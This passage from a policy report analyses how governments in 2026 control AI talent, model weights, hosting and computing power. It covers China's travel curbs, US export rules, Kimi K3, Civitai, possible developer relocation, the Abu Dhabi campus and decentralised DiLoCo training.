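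The order could still affect AI companies a good deal, because they can easily break technology-transfer rules without shipping anything. Song and Guan warn that cloud storage, remote access and conversation could all count as a transfer. They advise companies to take particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor.

Press accounts describe a stricter system. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that China had restricted foreign travel for leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September it reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed Beijing's approval even for short trips abroad. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), The Business Times' reprint of the September report, relies on unnamed sources and says the government planned to add more names over time. The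 industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

No published rule requires AI researchers at private companies to get this approval. Bloomberg's account is still plausible, because China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies. If it is right, officials are extending those restrictions to the private sector through unpublished instructions. An instruction passed on by an employer is much harder for a researcher to challenge than a formal exit ban, and outsiders cannot count how many people such instructions affect.

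### American rules on sharing and helping

US export controls apply to what people share and, in a few fields, to whom they help. The United States does not require its AI researchers to get permission to travel.

Under section 734.13 of the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, even in an office conversation, counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Lawyers call this a deemed export. It needs a licence only if sending the same technology to that country would need one. Permanent residents of the United States and people with refugee status or asylum are not foreign persons under this rule, so a company could need a licence to show designs to a Chinese engineer on a work visa but not to a Chinese engineer with a green card.

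The rule affects chip companies more than AI laboratories. The control list covers many kinds of chip technology, although BIS left deemed exports out of the new licence requirements in its October 2022 advanced-chip controls. Most know-how about training language models is not on the list. The rules do not cover published research or most university research that researchers are free to publish. The November 2026 rule also took model weights off the control list.

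Section 744.6 restricts what US persons may do, wherever they are. Since October 2022 they have needed a licence to help factories in China make advanced chips, for example by delivering or servicing equipment, even if the equipment is entirely foreign. BIS later exempted US persons who do this work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries. The section also covers support for weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. In its May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that this could include helping to train an AI model for a Chinese company, if the US person knows that the model will serve one of those purposes.

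None of these provisions stops an American from joining a foreign AI laboratory as such. AI has no counterpart to the old ban on technical assistance with encryption. A researcher can move from San Francisco to a laboratory in Paris and work on language models there without permission from BIS.

A job at a Chinese laboratory is riskier. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so even American technology that is not on the Commerce Control List needs a licence to go there. An American could work for Zhipu but could not lawfully tell its engineers about unpublished methods learned at an American company. General skill is exempt in practice because people cannot leave it behind, and the line between skill and technology is hard to draw or police. Trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements also limit what researchers may disclose. Non-compete clauses add little in California,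 which does not enforce most of them.

### Where researchers train and work

Studies of where AI researchers go usually rely on conference papers. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied the Chinese economy, looked up the degrees and employers of a sample of researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which used papers from 2022, found that 47 per cent of these researchers had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States. But 42 per cent worked in the United States, while 28 per cent worked in China, up from 11 per cent in 2019. Many Chinese graduates had therefore gone to America.

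*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) follows 100 Chinese researchers from MacroPolo's 2019 sample who were working at American institutions at that time. Six years later, 87 of them still were. They had already settled in the United States before the chip controls and the recent boom, so the figure is weak evidence about the choices of someone finishing a doctorate now.

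DeepSeek built a competitive model without a large group of returnees. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Zegart and Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's five main papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China.

All three counts depend on published papers, which is a growing weakness because the leading companies publish less than they used to. The people with the most valuable unpublished knowledge are the most likely to be missing from the counts.

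### What a few people can carry

Manus ran with about 100 people and could move within months. Its agent coordinates AI models, including some that other companies trained, so the team did not have to move a training cluster. In that respect, Manus resembled RSA's small team in Brisbane.

Unlike writing encryption software, training a large model takes many specialized chips. DeepSeek published the design of V3, but a reader without the chips could not use it to train the model. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about eight weeks on a cluster of 2,048. That total leaves out the earlier research and failed experiments.

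Knowledge of those failures is much of what an experienced researcher can take to a new employer. Papers rarely explain which approaches wasted a month, how the team filtered its data, or what to do when a training run on thousands of chips becomes unstable. Someone who remembers these details can save a new team many expensive trials. A few such people could help a laboratory that already has chips and engineers a great deal, but would help one that has neither much less. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly, because methods change with each generation of models.

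Researchers can't memorise a training dataset, but they can carry it in their luggage. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of training text take up about 59 terabytes, at roughly four bytes per token. That is less than the 80 terabytes that four engineers flew to Malaysia. A finished model takes up even less space. Taking the data or the model without an employer's permission would be theft, and secure storage protects against that better than limits on travel do.

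A large team is also hard to move. No one at a frontier laboratory knows the whole development process, which depends on specialists in data, chips, networking and evaluation who are used to working together. A foreign company that hires ten of them still needs the others. Governments therefore have most reason to worry about a core team that leaves together, as Manus's did, or about experts who join a well-equipped competitor.

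Travel limits can slow the movement of both researchers and companies. But as Bloomberg's September report points out, they may also lead ambitious Chinese engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, before the government considers them important enough to keep.

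## Hosting models in another country

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them to a server abroad, as volunteers did with PGP when they mirrored the Oslo archive. Copying even a very large model takes only hours, and US export controls do not cover published weights. Running the copy is harder because it requires expensive chips. A government that wants to restrict a published model can therefore control the companies that run it for customers more easily than the files.

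### Copying a model and running it

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A line that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can deliver it in about 2.2 hours. To run the model at a useful speed, a computer normally has to hold all the weights in the memory of its AI chips. A standard server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of this memory, which is not enough for the model.

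Kimi K3, which the Beijing laboratory Moonshot launched in July 2026, is larger still, with 2.8 trillion weights according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Webster and Xu's *Kimi’s Tightrope* gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which works out to about 4.5 bits per weight.

| | One trillion weights at one byte each | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 terabyte | 1.56 terabytes |
| Download time at one gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours |
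| 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold the weights | 13 | 20 |

The chip counts are minimums, since a model also needs memory for the text it is processing. A company with three eight-chip servers could run K3 for its own staff, but a public service needs many copies running at once. Moonshot ran short of computing power after the launch and had to pause new sign-ups. The European clusters it later discussed renting, with 8,000 or more Blackwell chips, could hold about 500 copies of K3 if each copy took two servers. A Chinese company that serves its model from abroad therefore faces the same US limits on renting computing power as a company that trains one there.

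Offering K3 for download requires no AI chips, and a server with a ten-gigabit line could send out about 70 copies a day. That is enough to keep the model available, but a single university server could not meet worldwide demand for a popular model the way Oslo's did for PGP.

### Where people download weights

Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, an American company founded by French entrepreneurs, with headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris. It has to obey US law wherever it keeps its servers. More than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

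Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would continue to support models "from every model builder" and would not require anyone to use Nvidia chips. The Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

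Hugging Face would still be under US law after the sale, since Nvidia is American too. But Nvidia needs export licences from the US government, so officials could put informal pressure on it to remove a model. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to resist. As Business Standard points out, American businesses that run Chinese models still need computing infrastructure, and Nvidia sells the chips for it.

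ModelScope, the main Chinese host, belongs to Alibaba and is subject to Chinese law, so an American order to take down K3 would not bind it. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but developers there can get many of the same models from ModelScope or from unofficial mirrors. The United States could try to pressure Alibaba in other ways. In November 2026 it added one of the group's Singaporean subsidiaries to the Entity List, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. That listing concerns chips and has no direct effect on downloads.

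The Chinese government could also close ModelScope to foreigners. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. This could keep future models in China, but K3 is already on an American server and an unknown number of private ones.

File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent have no central host. Each person who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so no single server has to carry all the traffic. To stop the sharing, a government would have to pursue the participants one by one, in whatever countries they live. In March 2023 somebody used BitTorrent to leak the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers. The French company Mistral later chose to release several of its own models the same way. Downloaders can check that they have the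 right file by calculating a short string from its contents and comparing it with one the developer has published, much as the PGP volunteers used the checksums on the printed pages.

### Category 4E091

The United States has written only one export control specifically for model weights, category 4E091, which BIS created in the Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. An exporter would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 close allies.

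Grok 4 would have been above the threshold, with about five times as many operations. DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth as many operations as the threshold, and its weights were public anyway.

A related provision, section 734.9(l), extended the control to weights produced abroad with advanced chips subject to US export controls, so an American company could not have avoided 4E091 by training its model in Johor. This went further than the old encryption rules, which did not cover programs that foreigners wrote abroad on American computers.

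The exemption for published weights made 4E091 much looser than the encryption rules, which applied to software even after its author had published it. BIS had a practical reason to exempt them, since requiring a licence for one shipment achieves little when anyone can download the same file.

No company ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091, because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. BIS formally removed the category on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster), along with section 734.9(l) (Holland & Knight).

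An American developer can now publish weights on a server in any country without a licence from BIS and without first printing them in a book. A company would probably still need a licence to send unpublished weights to a business on the Entity List, such as Zhipu.

### Kimi K3 and the proposals in Washington

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own service, and published the weights later that month. American companies could then run a Chinese model that reportedly matched the best American ones in some tests, and at a much lower price.

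Some US officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models before K3 appeared. In 2025 the administration considered an executive order that would let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for any breach, according to The Week's *AI*. The Commerce Department also drafted rules based on its power to protect domestic supply chains. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked these efforts, according to an Axios report cited in Global Times' *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*. In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

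K3 revived the argument. Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI* reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". The administration also accused Moonshot of training its model on the answers of American models. Moonshot denied this, and GZERO Media reports that several AI researchers doubted that it was technically plausible.

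By early December 2026 the US government had not stopped private companies from downloading, hosting or running Chinese models. The restriction known to be in force was a Department of Homeland Security order that keeps DeepSeek's technology out of federal civilian systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

Officials were also discussing whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, quotes people who saw this as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

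A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November two House committees recommended removing Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the export measures lawmakers were trying to add to the year-end defence bill concerned chips.

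### What a restriction could achieve

The Entity List restricts what a company may receive from the United States, not what Americans may download from it. GZERO Media describes listing a laboratory as effectively cutting off American access to its models unless the user has a licence, but Zhipu's experience suggests otherwise, as it has continued to publish weights since it was listed. The House Homeland Security Committee describes Zhipu's newest open-weight model as able to build complete cyberattack tools on its own.

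Sanctions would go further because they can forbid Americans from doing any business with a company. But it is unclear whether downloading a public file counts as doing business. The main US sanctions law exempts information such as books and films. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Webster and Xu cite, suggests that a court could treat downloading an open model as an exempt transfer of information.

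Moonshot weakened this defence with its licence for K3. A company that sells access to the model as a cloud service and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Webster and Xu call the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Such an agreement is clearly a business transaction, so sanctions could prohibit it. The Commerce Department could also use another power to block technology transactions with companies from countries it classes as foreign adversaries.

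Sanctions on Moonshot would therefore threaten the large American services that offer K3 to customers. A bank that had downloaded the model for internal use and had no contract with Moonshot would be in a stronger legal position. Running the model internally would still require owned or rented chips, so losing the commercial services would matter more to small companies.

The government could instead order Hugging Face to remove K3, if it found a legal basis that survived in court. ModelScope could still offer the download, and people who already had the file could upload it elsewhere under another name or with slight changes, which would make it harder to recognise. The House Homeland Security Committee compares copies of a model with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion replacing, and concludes that the copies are far harder to trace. Anysphere, an American company,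 built the main model for its Cursor programming tool on a Moonshot model, so many Cursor users may have relied on a Chinese model without knowing it.

A source at a Chinese laboratory, quoted in Business Standard, thought that lawmakers might make it illegal to download and deploy the models. Large companies would probably comply with such a ban, because they have lawyers and customers who ask questions. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved American service providers, and a government could identify and regulate those providers. It would have far more trouble finding a programmer who runs a smaller model at home.

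The value of a ban therefore depends on its purpose. If officials mainly fear that American business will come to depend on Chinese suppliers, they can reduce that risk considerably by regulating cloud services and large users. A ban on downloads would do much less to stop criminals, who are unlikely to obey it. The House committees cite an attack on South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a DeepSeek model.

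A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies told the administration that restrictions would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading, according to The Week. More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, also signed a letter against restrictions. All of them have a financial interest in cheap open models or in the computing power that runs them. They are probably right that restrictions would not stop copying, though they may understate how much legal risk would reduce commercial use.

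Others have proposed regulation short of a ban. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, favours mandatory safety testing for every model, wherever it comes from. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also opposes a ban but thinks ignoring the security risks would be a mistake. Testing requirements would be easiest to enforce against the same cloud services and large companies, since an anonymous downloader could skip the test.

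### Civitai leaves the United Kingdom

Civitai, an American website where people share image-generation models, began blocking British visitors in July 2025, just before new duties to protect children took effect under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. Sites that allowed pornography had to check visitors' ages, and many others had to assess and reduce the risks to children. Companies that failed to comply could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Civitai said the costs and legal risks were too much for a company of its size.

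Moving its servers would not have helped the company, because the Act applies to any site with a significant number of British users, wherever it is hosted. The only way to escape the Act was to stop serving those users. The encryption controls, by contrast, had left foreign programmers free to supply the world from countries with looser rules.

The block restricted access to Civitai's site but did not remove any models. Civitai's servers estimated a visitor's country from their internet address, so a user in Britain could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. They could also get the files from friends abroad. People who did not know how to use a VPN, or did not care enough to pay for one, lost access to the site.

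Earlier that year, in May 2025, Civitai had banned models designed to imitate real people for all its users, under pressure from payment companies. Users uploaded many of the models to Hugging Face, where the technology news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 by July. The payment companies had more influence than the British government over what Civitai carried worldwide, but neither could control the copies users had already downloaded.

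Britain's power over Civitai came from the threat of a fine, which Civitai could avoid by giving up its British audience. Hugging Face would find that harder because it sells services to businesses as well as hosting free downloads. A host with paying customers in a country has more reason to follow that country's rules, even if its servers and headquarters are elsewhere.

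## Whether an American AI developer could leave

Civitai stopped serving British users but remained an American company. A developer that wanted to escape American rules altogether would have to stop being an American company, and as of early December 2026 no leading developer was known to have done so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were all still headquartered in the United States. Even RSA, the closest precedent, moved only the work it could not export and kept its head office in California.

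"Leaving" can mean moving the headquarters, building data centres abroad or withdrawing a product from a market. Moving the headquarters may change which government's rules apply to the company worldwide. Building a data centre abroad adds capacity but leaves the company American, and withdrawing a product doesn't move any development. Most threats to leave have been about withdrawing products or moving to another US state, and most of what has gone abroad is data centres.

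### Threats and what came of them

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" there if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced an office in Dublin that September, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Altman had threatened to withdraw ChatGPT from the EU, not to move development, which OpenAI did mainly in San Francisco.

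Some companies withheld products from European markets. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In 2024 Meta chose not to offer the EU its models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation, but it kept its research laboratory in Paris.

In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that leaving over the bill made no sense, because it applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters. Governor Gavin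 Newsom vetoed the bill, so Kwon's prediction was never tested. The next year Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans, and the leading companies stayed in California.

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's conversion to a more conventional business. OpenAI denied having such a plan. After the state's attorney general accepted the conversion, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he had told the attorney general the company would not threaten to leave if sued.

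Companies sometimes carry out threats to leave California. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the head offices of SpaceX and X to Texas, and he did. But a company that moves from California to Texas keeps the same federal government, export rules, currency and stock market, so his example provides little evidence about moving abroad.

No leading developer seems to have threatened to leave the United States during the September 2026 debate about slowing AI development. Several were asking for more oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were raising alarms about safety, while critics worried about innovation and competition with China (Revell, 2026, *Top AI companies call for safety measures while critics warn regulation could*). President Trump resisted a slowdown and attacked Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts as talk of AI's "existential" risks go*). In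 October, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*).

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, wanted product liability rather than an approval regime to discipline developers, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). A company could not escape liability by relocating either, as long as it kept selling to Americans.

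Developers that dislike a rule can also challenge it in court, which costs less than leaving. In April 2026 xAI sued to stop Colorado from enforcing a law on AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing and credit. The company argued that the law violated its freedom of speech, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law*. Moving its offices would not have exempted xAI, because the law covers developers doing business in Colorado.

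### Britain's approach to Anthropic

Anthropic had a stronger reason to consider leaving than any of its rivals. In early 2026 the US government blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use its Claude models for surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. A judge temporarily blocked the designation. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, invited the company to move there.

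The British government proposed less ambitious steps, from a larger London office to listing Anthropic's shares in both Britain and the United States. One person familiar with the plans called the dual listing "the dream". Anthropic then had about 200 employees in Britain. It remained in San Francisco, and on 26 October it filed to sell shares to the public in the United States.

In June, Trump banned foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, citing security risks, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). Britain lobbied for an exemption, but officials in Washington said there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*).

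A ban like this gives a developer with many foreign customers a reason to leave. It also suggests that the government could act against a departing company before it had moved much. Now that BIS no longer controls model weights as such, a developer could send them to a friendly country without a clean rewrite like the one RSA's Brisbane team had to do. But a government that can cut off foreign access to a finished model within days would probably try to stop the developer from moving the model abroad.

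### What a full move needs

The largest AI data centres are in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. All the data centres operating in the Middle East total roughly 1,000 megawatts, according to figures cited in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). Another 2,200 megawatts are under construction there and 12,000 are planned. A developer that left today would therefore struggle to find an empty site as large as its old one, and would have to build one or wait for one.

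American developers are more likely to move abroad for electricity than for any other requirement. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Egan (2025) describes permits and energy supply as limits on building data centers in the United States. She warns that undemocratic countries with money, spare energy and flexible regulation want to build data centers large enough to train the most advanced models.

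An American AI developer that moved to Abu Dhabi or Paris would still get its chips from the same supplier, and the foreign direct product rule would keep those chips under US export law.

A developer that moved abroad might still rent data-centre space from an American company. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects described as serving AI, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. The United States can claim authority over these operators because of their nationality, in addition to any control it has over the chips.

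Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is on American soil. If American companies operate 48 per cent of the rest, roughly three-quarters of world capacity is either in the United States or run by American companies abroad. This figure is rough because it mixes capacity with money spent. The researchers' data also ends in the third quarter of 2024, and they could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 per cent of the investment.

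Staff can move more easily than data centres, and most know-how about training language models needs no export licence. But the company would have to persuade hundreds of specialists and their families to move to the same place at about the same time. A group of them could more easily resign and start a new company abroad. When Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, he based his new company in Paris, though he was pursuing a different kind of AI and not escaping American rules.

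Capital is available abroad, but foreign investors have been willing to fund AI developers in the United States. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic's investors expect it to be worth between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion when it goes public. Few stock markets outside New York could absorb a company of that size.

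The developer would also want to keep its American customers, but it would then still have to follow American rules on products sold in the United States. If it gave up those customers, it would be free of those rules but lose much of the income that pays for training.

Finally, some country has to want the company and be able to protect it. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held in only one of its zones there. Britain is safer and wants Anthropic, but it lacks the Gulf's cheap energy and room to build.

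A company would not stop being American by opening an office abroad. If its shareholders place it under a new foreign parent and keep at least 80 per cent of the shares, US tax law generally still treats the parent as American. The law exempts groups that already have at least a quarter of their staff, assets and income in the new country, a condition no leading developer is likely to meet. Selling the company to a foreign buyer would avoid this tax rule but prompt a security review, and the president could block the sale.

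### The American-backed campus in Abu Dhabi

The United States and the UAE agreed in May 2025 to build a 5,000-megawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, more than five times the size of Colossus 2. Egan reports that the deal would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A year's imports would draw around 1,000 megawatts, not counting cooling, at about 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server rack.

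Khazna, a data-centre company owned by the Emirati AI group G42, is building the campus in stages. The main project there is Stargate UAE, a 1,000-megawatt site whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). A Khazna executive said in August 2026 that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement, and that he expected to hand over the first capacity by the end of the year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). The first 200 megawatts would be about a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity, so the campus is still far less useful for training models than its plans suggest.

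The chips arrived slowly because Washington had to approve them. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) reports that approval depended on security guarantees and a specially regulated computing environment. The first shipment had arrived by May 2026, a year after the agreement. At the estimated 2 kilowatts a chip, the whole allowance would use about 70 megawatts.

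In July 2026 BIS replaced individual approvals with a standing arrangement, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). UAE government agencies can now receive advanced chips without a licence, and so can eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list and would have to ask BIS to add it. The Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Companies on the list still need a licence for prohibited uses, which since November have included renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

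G42 and its subsidiary Core42 got the same access to chips, but only until 6 April 2027. To keep it after that, they must become American companies or apply to BIS. The rule does not specify how a company in Abu Dhabi becomes American. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that it could mean moving the headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing the shareholders. She expects G42 to try to keep its status without restructuring.

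OpenAI can therefore use a great deal of computing power in Abu Dhabi, mainly because it is American and the US government approves. G42 is under pressure to become American to keep the same privilege. The campus shows that an American developer could put much of its training abroad, but the terms would make it hard to use the site to escape American rules.

### Giving up the American parent

The November rule similarly favours American companies by exempting them from the new country licences for Brazil and four South-East Asian states. Companies without an exemption can still seek licences for the UAE, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS will presume approval of their applications.

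BIS has not said what would happen to an American developer that moved its headquarters and parent company abroad. Under the rules as written, it would probably lose these exclusions.

| Where the chips go | American headquarters and parent | Headquarters and parent in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | No licence for the eight listed companies | Licence, unless BIS approves the company; applications presumed approved |
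| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No licence, but monthly reports | Licence, decided case by case |
| Britain | No licence | No licence |

The loss would matter most to a company with sites in the Gulf or South-East Asia. If it did all its training in Britain, it could keep importing Nvidia chips without a licence, at least for now. The Commerce Department can extend the licence requirement to more countries. The government might well look for a way to do so if its leading AI company had just left over safety rules, though BIS justified the existing list by the risk that chips would reach China.

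### Training across many small sites

A developer might try to spread a training run over many small sites, perhaps in several countries, instead of using one enormous one. The difficulty is that an ordinary internet connection cannot carry the data that chips usually exchange during training. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and in the usual method all the chips share their calculated adjustments after every step. Inside a data centre, fast cables can carry this traffic.

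Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method in 2023 that greatly reduces it, called DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training). It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own portion of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a few hundred steps, and the copies drift apart.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the start of the round and sends the others that difference.
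4. The sites average the differences and use the average to update the original copy. They all begin the next round from the result.

If θ stands for the shared weights at the start of a round and θᵢ for the weights at site *i* after its local training, the average difference among *k* sites is

Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ(θᵢ − θ).

The simplest version multiplies Δ by a chosen step size and adds the result to θ. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries forward part of the updates from earlier rounds and helps the merged model improve steadily.

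Suppose several sites are training a model with 70 billion weights for 100,000 steps, and each step takes 10 seconds of computing. At two bytes per weight, a full set of adjustments is 140 gigabytes, which takes nearly 19 minutes to send at one gigabit per second.

| | Sharing after every step | Sharing every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 100,000 | 200 |
| Data sent by each site | 14 petabytes | 28 terabytes |
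| Time spent sending | 3.5 years | 2.6 days |
| Time spent computing | 11.6 days | 11.6 days |

If the sites share adjustments only every 500 steps, a run that would otherwise be impossible takes about two weeks. Compressing the adjustments to fewer bits would save more. Douillard and colleagues found that eight sites sharing every 500 steps trained a model about as well as the usual method. However, their models had at most 400 million weights, and adding sites beyond eight helped less.

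DiLoCo also doesn't reduce the memory each site needs, because every site holds a complete copy of the model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes, or 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A site with fewer chips would have to split the model with neighbouring sites, which would bring back much of the traffic that DiLoCo saves.

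Volunteers and start-ups have used such methods to train models. Prime Intellect, a company in San Francisco, finished training INTELLECT-1 in November 2024. The model had 10 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, using up to 14 servers at a time across three continents. The largest training run over the internet with published details appears to be Covenant-72B, from early 2026, which had 72 billion weights and used about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join that run. Its developers reported results comparable to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

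By the usual approximation of six operations per weight per token, Covenant-72B took:

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 1,000 times as much computation to train as Covenant-72B. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both rates held, decentralised training would catch up in about five years. But Covenant-72B used only about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which finished some 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than for leading models, though two runs are too few to establish a trend.

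Prime Intellect itself trained its later INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster of 512 chips. Training is still faster, and faults are easier to find, when a company can get enough chips in one place.

A developer using small sites would also need a huge number of chips. A site with 758 H100s, just over the November rule's threshold for Chinese tenants, could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Matching the computation used to train Grok 4 in that time would take about 215 such sites, with some 163,000 chips in total, even if the distance between sites did not reduce efficiency. The developer would have to buy or rent those chips from companies that know who their customers are.

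Spreading chips across many sites does not exempt a developer from laws that count total computing, either. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, however many sites are used. The November rule also counts linked data centres together, but only for access by Chinese companies and others from embargoed countries. Decentralised training is more useful to a group that wants to make a modest model without depending on any single host than to a leading developer trying to keep its lead.

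### Would strict rules drive development abroad?

People who expect strict rules to drive development abroad can point to the encryption controls and to the Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia. Both show that companies will move work abroad when a restriction is burdensome enough. AI developers have more money than RSA had, and several governments would welcome them. If the United States banned large training runs while the UAE allowed them, a developer could gain a great deal by training in Abu Dhabi.

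This argument is stronger for a limit on training than for most of the rules that developers have faced. SB 1047, SB 53, the Colorado law and the EU's AI Act all apply to companies that offer their models in the jurisdiction, so a developer cannot avoid them by moving its headquarters and can only withdraw the product. But a developer could obey a ban on training within the United States by training elsewhere, and could then sell the finished model to Americans unless the law also covered imports.

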